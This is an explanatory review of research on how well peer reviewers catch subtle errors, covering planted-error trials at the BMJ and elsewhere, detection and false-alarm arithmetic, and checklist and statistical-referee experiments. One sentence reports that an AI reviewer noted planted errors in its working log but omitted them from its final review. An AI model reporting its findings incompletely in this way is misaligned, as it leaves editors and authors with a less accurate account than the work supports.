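# How well people detect subtle errors in research

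## What counts as a missed error, and how it is measured

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers, called referees, to judge a manuscript before publication. Replicators who rerun studies, programmers who review code, and auditors paid to check published papers also look for mistakes, mostly at a later stage. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have run experiments to measure how many mistakes such checkers catch. This matters more now that AI systems write whole papers, because people still have to decide which papers to trust.

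A subtle error changes a paper's conclusion, or removes the grounds for it, but is not apparent on an ordinary reading. A wrong page number in a reference does not count, because it leaves the conclusion and its grounds intact. An abstract that flatly contradicts the results does not count either, because any attentive reader will see the contradiction.

Whether a mistake is serious enough to count is partly a matter of judgement. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search published AI papers for mistakes. They called a mistake substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. Among 263 mistakes that human experts had confirmed as real, the model rated 76 as substantive and the experts rated 86. Only 62 mistakes were on both lists, out of 100 that were on at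 least one.

### Four kinds of error

A flawed method is a procedure that cannot support the claim, even if carried out perfectly. *(Errors in statistical tests)³* (Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2008) describes one case. In 2004, García-Berthou and Alcaraz reported that the last digits of p-values in the journal *Nature* were unevenly spread, and they attributed this to mistakes in copying and calculation. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work.) Their test assumed a continuous quantity, but a last digit can take only ten values. The referees missed this, and readers had opened the article more than 25,000 times by the time another researcher, Jeng, pointed it out in 2006.

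A wrong calculation is a slip in arithmetic, in a formula or in copying a result. Phillips and his co-authors give the example of a relative risk of 1.07 printed as 1.70, which turns a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase. They think a paper's main result might get enough scrutiny to prevent this, but a typical study in their field reports dozens of such estimates, and any of them may end up in a later policy analysis.

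A conclusion can also go beyond the data. Suppose a trial with too few patients to detect a benefit finds none, and the researchers conclude that the drug does not work. The numbers are right and the method may be reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of the reviewers failed to realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

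The fourth kind is a mismatch between the paper and what was done. If researchers measure ten outcomes and report only the three that came out well, every sentence in the paper may be true. To imitate this, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, deleted a psychology paper's disclosures about preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. None of the AI systems he tested flagged the omissions. Often only the research record (the code, logs, raw outputs and plans behind a paper) can show whether the paper matches what was done, and even with the record the comparison is not easy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that automated verifiers with access to execution logs detected nearly all planted execution failures but fewer inconsistencies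 between paper and code.

### What referees are asked to do

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers to judge whether a submission is technically sound, its claims are well supported and its methods are appropriate, along with its clarity, significance and originality. For papers whose main contribution is a proof, NeurIPS makes correctness the primary criterion in its *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), but reviewers "are not expected to verify every line". They should examine the core arguments closely enough to reach a high level of confidence. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, puts more weight on checking and tells reviewers in its review form to consider whether the assumptions, proofs and derivations are correct.

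Most referees cannot check everything in a manuscript. Phillips and colleagues, themselves reviewers and editors, write that referees seldom have the data or the code, and would not realistically have time to go through them. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a training trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said that guidance on how to review was lacking. Some of the errors that pass review are therefore ones that the referee had neither the means nor the instructions to check for.

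### Four ways of counting

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers miss requires knowing how many errors the papers contain. Nobody knows this for ordinary papers, because only a perfect reviewer could compile a complete list. Researchers have found four substitutes for such a list.

The most direct way to measure missed errors is to insert known errors into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many each one reports. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers in trials of this type usually catch between a quarter and a third of the errors.

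The weakness of planted errors is that the experimenter decides how hard they are to find. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and his first set was so basic that AI models found them at once. He made the test harder partly by deleting necessary information, and all seven errors that no system caught in the end were deletions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. In mathematics these ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. Detection mostly rose as the errors became more blatant, so a single detection rate means little without a description of the planted errors. Their "subtle" level also includes typos, which change no conclusion. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the definition above by inserting only errors that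 invalidate one of a paper's key claims.

Planting errors overstates detection if they are cruder than natural ones, but it can also understate detection. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, notes that some reviewers in the BMJ trial recommended rejection before they had identified all the planted errors. According to *ProReviewer* (2026), the AI reviewer ProReviewer identified some planted errors in its working log but left them out of its final review. A reviewer who finds a genuine flaw that the experimenter did not plant usually gets no credit for it. Planting also gives no information about how common errors are in real papers, which Litvak regards as the most important limit of his own study.

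A study can be repeated by reproduction, which reruns the original analysis on the original data, or by replication, which tests the original claim with new data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. The other 74% did not necessarily contain errors, because a paper also fails this test when its authors don't send usable data and code. Replications also overcount errors, since a correct finding can fail to reappear by chance or because the new participants or conditions differ from the original ones.

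Both forms undercount too. A reproduction that repeats a flawed analysis gets the same flawed answer. A replication can support a paper whose method was wrong, which is roughly how the dispute about last digits ended. Jeng's correction raised the 2004 paper's p-value from 0.043 to 0.086, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and he concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Phillips and colleagues then added 190 p-values from *Nature* to the original 181, and the digits departed from an even spread with a p-value below 0.001. The original finding held up, so the 2004 paper would count as a success in a tally of replications, even though the pattern looked more like a preference for publishing significant results than like the random slips originally proposed.

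A consistency check uses a paper's reported numbers, without new data, to test whether they can all be true together. For instance, it can test whether a p-value matches the test statistic beside it. Many of the errors it catches are trivial, such as a misprinted statistic that affects no conclusion, and these inflate the count of errors that matter. It also misses errors that leave the arithmetic intact, including most flawed methods and overstated conclusions.

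Language models have extended this approach to formulas and derivations. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 machine-learning papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in far fewer papers, 24% to 36% depending on the venue. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, so its totals include some false flags and omit some real errors. Less careful set-ups do worse. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models labelled most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". A spot check found that some of these labels were wrong and that others referred to real but minor errors.

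The last method is to wait for later correction. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted just over 49,000 retractions among nearly 42 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, or 0.12%. The rate was 0.34% in electrical engineering and computer science, around a hundredth of the share of machine-learning papers in which Bianchi's checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake. The two figures rest on different definitions and sets of papers, but even a generous allowance for false flags would not close the gap.

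Retraction counts miss errors partly because people who notice them often keep quiet. Houghton cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications but only 13% had reported one. Publishers also differ in how readily they act. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found rates from 4 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, and argues that such rates reflect a publisher's willingness and capacity to act as well as the amount of misconduct. Counts for recent years are also lower because retractions take time. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies that found a wait of about two years for honest mistakes and up to 40 months for misconduct.

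Many retractions also have causes other than subtle error. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* covers 181 papers, of which 63.0% were retracted for misconduct and 21.5% for honest error. Voluntary withdrawals are a closer match for subtle errors, but the withdrawal notes often don't make clear what the error was. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) starts from 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, mostly over critical errors. After a language model screened the withdrawal notes, only 2,190 papers remained for which the author had clearly specified the error.

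### Detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate

The value of a review depends on three quantities. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound papers or passages that the reviewer reports as flawed. The base rate is the share of papers under review that contain the error in question.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are seriously flawed, a base rate of 10%. A reviewer catches 30% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

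| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Only a quarter of the 120 flagged papers are really flawed. Among the 880 that pass, 70 are flawed, or 8.0%. Before the review a reader who picked a paper at random had a 10% chance of getting a flawed one; afterwards the chance is about 8%. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flawed papers among those that pass is

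*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

The 30% is in line with the planted-error trials, while the other two figures are round numbers for illustration. If the reviewer never raised a false alarm, 7.2% of the passed papers would still be flawed. Doubling the detection rate to 60%, with the false alarm rate at its original value, lowers the share to 4.7%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 30%, equal to the original detection rate, the reviewer passes 700 papers of which 70 are flawed, the same 10% share as before the review. A high detection rate is therefore not evidence of skill unless the false alarms are also counted.

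Many experiments do not count false alarms. Litvak did not attempt to, but observed that the systems that caught more of his planted errors tended to raise more issues in general. Zubeldia and colleagues gave every reviewer system a clean copy of each paper alongside the altered ones to measure false alarms directly. The 83.2% that Bianchi and colleagues report is precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right. Precision depends on the base rate. The reviewer in the table has a precision of 25%, but if only 10 of the 1,000 papers were flawed, it would fall to about 3% with no change in the reviewer's skill.

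Detection rates also depend on whether a study counts papers or errors. The table counts papers, whereas most planted-error trials count individual errors, with several in each paper. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each of three serious errors in a manuscript, the chance of finding at least one is 66%. A reviewer can therefore miss most of the errors in a bad paper and still find a reason to reject it.

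## The BMJ trial: nine planted errors and 607 reviewers

In the early 2000s, researchers at the BMJ and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine tested whether a short course could make the journal's referees better at finding mistakes. They counted the mistakes each referee found, so the trial also measured how much referees miss without training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported the results of the training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later used the same data to identify which errors reviewers found and missed.

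### How the trial worked

The researchers considered 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part, and the 2008 analysis covers 607. They chose three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Each trial tested a way of organising clinical work. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

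Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. The researchers then randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. The workshop covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, and the package used the same materials. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training and the third at about six months. Two researchers who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the major errors in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

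The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They were unpaid, had three weeks to review each paper, and received only the standard BMJ guidance.

### Which errors reviewers found

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, according to Houghton. The later averages probably overstate how well the whole group would have done, because the number of reviewers fell from 522 for the first paper to 418 for the third, and those who left after the first review had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

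Reviewers also differed a great deal. The standard deviation of the number of errors they found in the first paper was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of spotting each error. Some reviewers were evidently much better than others, or tried much harder.

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences who gets the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found this error, but fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection found it in any of the papers. This second group also found fewer errors overall.

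Reviewers found the other eight errors less often. If half of all reviewers found the biased randomisation in the first paper, an average of only 26% can have found each of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect errors, particularly in a study's context (roughly, its justification and its relation to earlier work).

A likely reason for the difference is that anyone trained in clinical trials can recognise biased randomisation by applying a standard rule to the methods section alone, whereas judging a study's context requires knowledge that is not in the manuscript. The trial may exaggerate this difficulty, because the researchers sent the same papers to everyone, while an editor would normally look for referees who know the subject, although the researchers tried to limit the problem by choosing topics that apply to all areas of health care, such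 as medical records.

### What training changed

The three groups did about equally well before training. Afterwards, the trained reviewers found more of the major errors:

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper, at about six months | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

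On the second paper, training helped the workshop group find a little less than one extra error and the self-taught group find one. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent by the third paper, where the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for each reviewer's first score and for the number of comparisons.

The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. The improvement may have come from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a systematic review, interprets what appear to be the same data more favourably. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7 (95% confidence interval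 for the difference 0.20 to 0.90), and rates the evidence as low in certainty. On either interpretation, trained reviewers missed more than five of the nine errors on average.

Editors also rated the reviews on a five-point scale. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on the second paper, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The groups did not differ significantly on the third paper. The reviewers had expected more. After the workshop, 81% of those who answered a question about it thought their reviews would improve.

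Training had a more lasting effect on recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, against 76% of the untrained group. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, against 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this poor, but the researchers sent out no sound papers, so nobody knows whether the trained reviewers would have rejected more of those too.

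Schroter and colleagues wrote that they could not recommend the training they had tested. In the same issue of the BMJ, *BMJ training for peer reviewers* (Schroter and Groves, 2004) announced free courses in London and a training pack. Their reason was that the journal should not rely on luck to get good reviewers.

Other kinds of training have not done much better. Over four years, Houry, Green and Callaham randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive either the journal's written materials alone or the materials plus a mentor (*Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, 2012). The mentor, an experienced and highly rated reviewer, discussed each of the newcomer's first three reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials of mentoring, written feedback and the BMJ courses, with 616 reviewers, and found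 no effect on review quality, though the results varied considerably between trials. Cochrane's review of ten trials reached a similar conclusion, but with little confidence in most of the evidence, because most of the trials were small and lacked important information.

Experience does not seem to make reviewers better. Raloff's *Peer review* describes a study in which Callaham, an editor and emergency physician, found that reviewers' performance falls over time and that they differ mainly in how fast it falls.

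Longer training may work better. Earlier observational research found that reviewers with extended training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, although people who choose such training may differ in other ways. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer, structured programmes and suggests testing how accurately reviewers find known problems in manuscripts. Journals could use manuscripts like those in the BMJ trial to choose referees.

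### Two experiments from 1998

Two earlier experiments had found similar detection rates. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them failed to realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

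Baxt and colleagues grouped their 199 reviewers by recommendation. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who recommended revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. As in the BMJ trial, reviewers who gave more favorable recommendations had found fewer of the errors.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers find more errors if they don't know who wrote a paper, or if they have to sign their reports. They took a paper the BMJ had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers in five groups. Four groups covered the combinations of named or anonymous authors and signed or unsigned reports. The fifth reviewed the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing it was part of a study.

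The researchers received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly. Hiding the names seemed to make reviewers more lenient. Their odds of recommending rejection were about half those of reviewers who knew the names, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0.

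All the participants in the later BMJ trial knew they were in a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that this could have made them try harder, because somebody was watching, or less hard, because nothing depended on the result. The 1998 experiment included reviewers who did not know they were being studied. They and an otherwise identical group who did know identified a combined average of 1.9 weaknesses, close to everyone else. So there is no sign that awareness made a large difference, although a combined average could hide a small one.

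### Do referees stop once they have seen enough?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the BMJ's eight-error paper without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the editors that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to take a closer look if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same, and argues that the experimenters treated reviewing as a technical search for errors when it is a matter of judgement.

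Her objection is serious, since a count of errors would give her a poor score even though her verdict was correct. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers in the later trial may also have stopped early. The detection rates for reviewers who recommended rejection are therefore lower limits, and the trials cannot show how many more errors these reviewers would have found if asked for a complete list.

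Stopping early does not explain the other reviewers' results, however. In both the BMJ trial and Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended revision or acceptance reported fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. If early stopping were the main cause of the low scores, they should have reported more, because someone who recommends revision has reason to list what needs fixing, and someone who recommends acceptance has presumably seen no fatal error that would make them stop.

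The recommendations also aren't affected by reviewers stopping early, because a reviewer who does so has already decided to reject. On the second BMJ paper, 24% of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection, despite its nine major errors. In Baxt's experiment the figure was 41%.

The link between finding errors and recommending rejection may run in both directions, since a reviewer who is unimpressed by a paper may look harder for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewed one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version,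 although the methods were identical. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to spot a flaw in a paper whose result they welcome.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the test papers were poorer than those BMJ reviewers would usually receive. Some participants also searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed that the work must be good, while others looked harder because they realised that someone had tampered with it.

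Studies of errors that were not planted have found lower detection rates. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions another in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. These included percentages that were impossible for a group of 200 patients, such as 18.1%, and changes that did not match the before and after values. The readers knew they were supposed to look for discrepancies, so they had less reason than a referee to stop after finding a few.

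These natural errors were missing information and faulty arithmetic, whereas most of those in the BMJ papers were flaws in method, which readers may find less dull to look for. The two studies therefore don't show that natural flaws in method are harder to find than planted ones, but they also give no reason to think that referees do much better on real papers.

The number of errors also matters. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors, the chance of finding at least one would be 95%, compared with 29% for a paper with a single major error. The chance of finding that single error might be higher if reviewers read better papers more closely, but we can't tell from the three experiments because all their papers contained many errors.

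### What several referees add

The three experiments scored each reviewer separately, but an editor usually has more than one report. If three referees each have an independent 29% chance of finding an error, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find it. For an error that only one referee in ten notices, the chance is 27%. Both figures are probably too high, because referees with similar training are likely to overlook the same things.

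The benefit also depends on how editors use the reports. EASE's *Number of reviewers and editors' rejection rate* (2010) describes a study by Schultz of 500 manuscripts submitted to *Monthly Weather Review*, whose editors were likely to reject a manuscript if any one reviewer recommended rejection. If an editor always did this and reviewers judged independently, two untrained reviewers from the BMJ trial would have led to the rejection of the second test paper about 94% of the time, even though each reviewer missed most of its nine major errors.

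Editors elsewhere seem to give a single negative report similar weight. Kravitz and colleagues (2010) studied 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Reviewers' agreement on whether to reject was barely better than chance. Editors rejected 88% of the manuscripts that all the reviewers wanted to reject and 20% of those that none did. The overall rejection rate was 48%, so they must have rejected about 70% of the manuscripts on which reviewers disagreed.

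This protects a journal well against papers with many flaws, because a referee may object to any one of them. It protects much less well against a paper that is sound apart from one subtle error, because the referees can warn the editor only if one of them finds that error.

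## Checklists, statistical referees and structured protocols

Because training improved referees' detection only slightly, some journals have tried changing the task instead. They give referees a list of specific things to look for, add a referee who concentrates on the statistics, or review a study's plan before anyone collects the data. Most of the experiments on lists and added referees come from medical journals.

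### What a reporting checklist asks

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. In the 2010 version, item 8a is the method used to generate the random allocation sequence. Writing "Patients were randomised" does not satisfy this item, but naming the computer program that produced the sequence would.

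Item 9 covers how the researchers hid the sequence until each patient had been assigned, for instance with sequentially numbered containers. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can hold back a very sick one, and the groups will then differ before treatment begins.

Under item 6a, researchers should define their outcomes completely, including how and when they measured them. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), Blanco, Schroter and colleagues accepted an answer only if it defined each outcome, explained how the results were summarised and gave the time points. If a report names "pain" as its outcome without giving a scale or time point, the researchers may have tried several and chosen the one with the best result.

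A complete report can still describe an unsound method. If researchers assigned patients by the last digit of their hospital numbers, and the doctors knew this, reporting it would satisfy items 8a and 9, but the trial would still be biased. A properly randomised trial fails both items if the report doesn't explain how patients were assigned. Completeness helps because it lets a referee judge the method. Reviewers in the BMJ trial found biased randomisation more often than any other error, but nobody can recognise it in a manuscript that doesn't describe the assignment.

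### The COBPeer study

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) compared a structured check with journals' existing peer reviews. They used the originally submitted versions of 119 randomised trial reports that were later published in 24 medical journals. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial report. Each took a short online course, then spent at most 30 minutes checking one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

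The tool divides eight areas of CONSORT into yes-or-no questions, and a single missing detail makes an area incomplete. For a ninth area, the researcher compares the primary outcome (the main result the trial was designed to measure) in the manuscript with the one in the public trial register. Adding, dropping or changing a primary outcome counts as switching it, which a referee cannot detect from the manuscript alone.

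Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who collect and combine all the trials on a question, examined every manuscript to establish the right answers. They called an area incomplete only if the gap would obstruct their work. They made nine judgements per manuscript, 1,071 in total, and found 421 faults, including 36 switched primary outcomes. Chauvin and colleagues credited the journals' usual review with finding a fault if any referee had raised it in the first round. Each manuscript had 2.5 referees on average.

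| Area | Faults found with COBPeer | Faults found by usual review | False alarms with COBPeer | False alarms from usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight CONSORT areas | 86% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Generation of the random sequence | 76% | 34% | 15% | 23% |
| Participant flow | 92% | 18% | 79% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

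Chauvin and colleagues report specificity, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. For the CONSORT areas, it was 61% with the tool and 77% in the usual review; for switched outcomes, it was 77% and 98%. In total, the early-career researchers using the tool found 352 of the 421 faults and raised 241 false alarms, while the journals' referees found 80 and raised 131. Per manuscript, the early-career researchers found about 2.3 more faults and raised roughly one more false alarm.

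In the usual reviews, referees questioned 19% of the faulty passages and 20% of the adequate ones across all nine areas, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which parts of the report were incomplete. On the study's main measure, the number of areas classified correctly out of nine, the usual reviews averaged 5.03 and the early-career researchers averaged 6.39, a difference of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.84). A reviewer who never raised a concern would have scored 5.46, because most of the areas were adequately reported.

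The referees' reports may still have been useful. The journals had not specifically asked referees to check reporting, and the referees had other things to assess. A request for more detail about something already adequately described counts here as a false alarm, but it may be reasonable.

### Where the false alarms came from

The early-career researchers marked the reporting of harms as incomplete in 113 of the 119 manuscripts. This gave them a detection rate of 97%, but marking every manuscript as incomplete would have given them 100%. They did much the same for participant flow, the account of how many patients entered, left and were analysed. But when they questioned a trial's registration, they were usually right.

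These two areas account for 78 of the 93 extra false alarms on the CONSORT items. Without them, the early-career researchers would have found 82% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 26%, while the usual review found 23% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 23%. This calculation somewhat overstates the tool's accuracy because it removes the worst areas after the results are known, but it suggests that a few badly calibrated questions cause most of the extra false alarms.

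This was partly predictable from participants' results in the online course. They correctly answered only 32% of its exercises on participant flow and 41% of those on harms, compared with 92% for the random sequence and 100% for registration. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a journal could require a minimum score before letting people review. The tool's strict rule about missing details may also have contributed to the problem, because the systematic reviewers ignored gaps that did not hinder them. When they rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups, without knowing which group had raised them, they changed their minds about only eight.

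The extra detection brought more false alarms for switched outcomes. The early-career researchers found 22 of the 36 switches, compared with four for the usual review, but they also reported 19 switches that had not happened, compared with two for the usual review. Just over half of their warnings were correct. If one manuscript in ten had a switched outcome, instead of almost one in three, fewer than a quarter of the warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The warnings could still be useful, because an editor can check each one against the register and the usual review missed 32 of the 36 switches.

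The study cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the training, having only one task, and knowing that the work was part of a research project. It also did not test experienced referees using COBPeer. Beginners can do this narrow job well enough to be useful, but the study does not show that they are better reviewers than experts.

### Adding a reviewer or adding a list

Because finding a gap improves a paper only if the authors then fill it, researchers at *Medicina Clínica*, a medical journal in Barcelona, measured the quality of manuscripts after revision. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports one trial, which tested two changes: adding a statistician to the clinical referees, and suggesting that referees use a reporting checklist. The researchers scored the manuscripts on the Goodman scale,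 which rates more than 30 features of a report from 1 to 5. Adding a statistician raised the score by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.3 to 2.1).

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce et al., 2016) combined this trial with an earlier one from the same journal, covering 105 manuscripts in all. Adding a statistician improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average manuscript reviewed by a statistician would score higher than about 72% of those reviewed without one. The pooled effect of a checklist, from two trials and 152 manuscripts, was 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61).

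The case for statistical referees is weaker than these figures suggest. The same team ran both trials at one journal, and the earlier trial analysed only 43 of the 82 manuscripts that entered it. The Goodman scale also rates how well a paper describes the research, so a badly designed study can score highly if its authors describe it clearly. The trials don't show how many wrong analyses the statisticians caught. Larger trials would help, but *The present and future of peer review* notes that consent and participation are difficult to get, and that the journals or papers that take part may not be typical.

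The second checklist trial in the pooled estimate was *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, published by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues in 2011. In an extra review, Cobo, a senior statistician, checked each paper against the relevant reporting guideline himself and asked its authors for whatever was missing. For most papers the guideline was STROBE, a counterpart of CONSORT for observational studies. The researchers took 92 papers that had passed ordinary review and randomly assigned 51 to the extra review and 41 to no further review.

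Overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, rose by 0.25 points more in the group with the extra review (−0.05 to 0.54). The researchers had hoped for 0.40. Four papers in the other group received the extra review by mistake, and grouping papers by the reviews they received gives a larger effect of 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63). The first estimate is safer because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. Quality improved in 43% of papers with the extra review and 20% of papers without it.

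Authors also followed the extra requests less closely than the ordinary referees' suggestions, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale (0.19 to 0.67). This might be because some requests came too late. For example, Cobo asked for the reasons behind a study's sample size, and authors who never had a reason cannot honestly supply one afterwards. Cobo and colleagues concluded that researchers need to know about the guidelines when they begin a study.

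The clearest benefit came from a smaller trial at *BMJ Open*. Blanco and colleagues randomly assigned 24 trial reports to ordinary review, either alone or with an extra check by Blanco, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well. He examined eight items and sent the authors precise requests with examples of good answers. After revision, the manuscripts he checked reported an average of 7.01 items adequately, against 5.68 for the others. The difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58) after adjustment for the manuscripts' original quality.

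Six manuscripts, three in each group, were rejected and never revised, so the researchers had to estimate their scores. Counting only the 18 revised manuscripts gives a larger difference of 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75). The effect disappears only on the extreme assumption that the three rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved and the three in the other group would have reached a perfect score. A more important limitation is that the researchers measured success with the same eight items that Blanco had asked the authors to fix. The result shows that authors respond to precise requests, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the paper.

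The trials suggest that a checklist works better when somebody has the job of applying it than when an editor only recommends it to referees. Applying it this way takes time. Blanco's check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, and Cobo spent about 69 minutes reading each paper and writing his review. By comparison, referees in the BMJ training trial spent a little under two hours on their entire review.

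### Requests that made papers worse

Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, looked at what ordinary referees ask for. They compared the first and last submitted versions of 93 trial reports in the BMC series of medical journals, which publish their referees' comments. After review, 38% of the reports still did not explain how the random sequence was generated, 54% did not explain how it was concealed, and 50% did not make clear whether patients or researchers were blinded to who got which treatment.

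Of the 46 reports that initially did not describe the random sequence, 11 (about a quarter) added a description during peer review. The shares were about 15% for concealment and 19% for blinding. These rates are close to the 20% detection rate of ordinary referees in the COBPeer study, but they also depend on whether authors made the changes they were asked to make.

Most of the changes that referees requested were improvements. In 27 reports, the authors toned down a conclusion to match the results. But in 15, they added subgroup or sensitivity analyses at the referee's request without telling readers that these were unplanned. A subgroup analysis looks at one kind of patient, such as women or people over 65. If a treatment has no effect, and researchers test five independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 23% chance of at least one apparently significant result. Readers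 can allow for this only if they know that the tests were unplanned.

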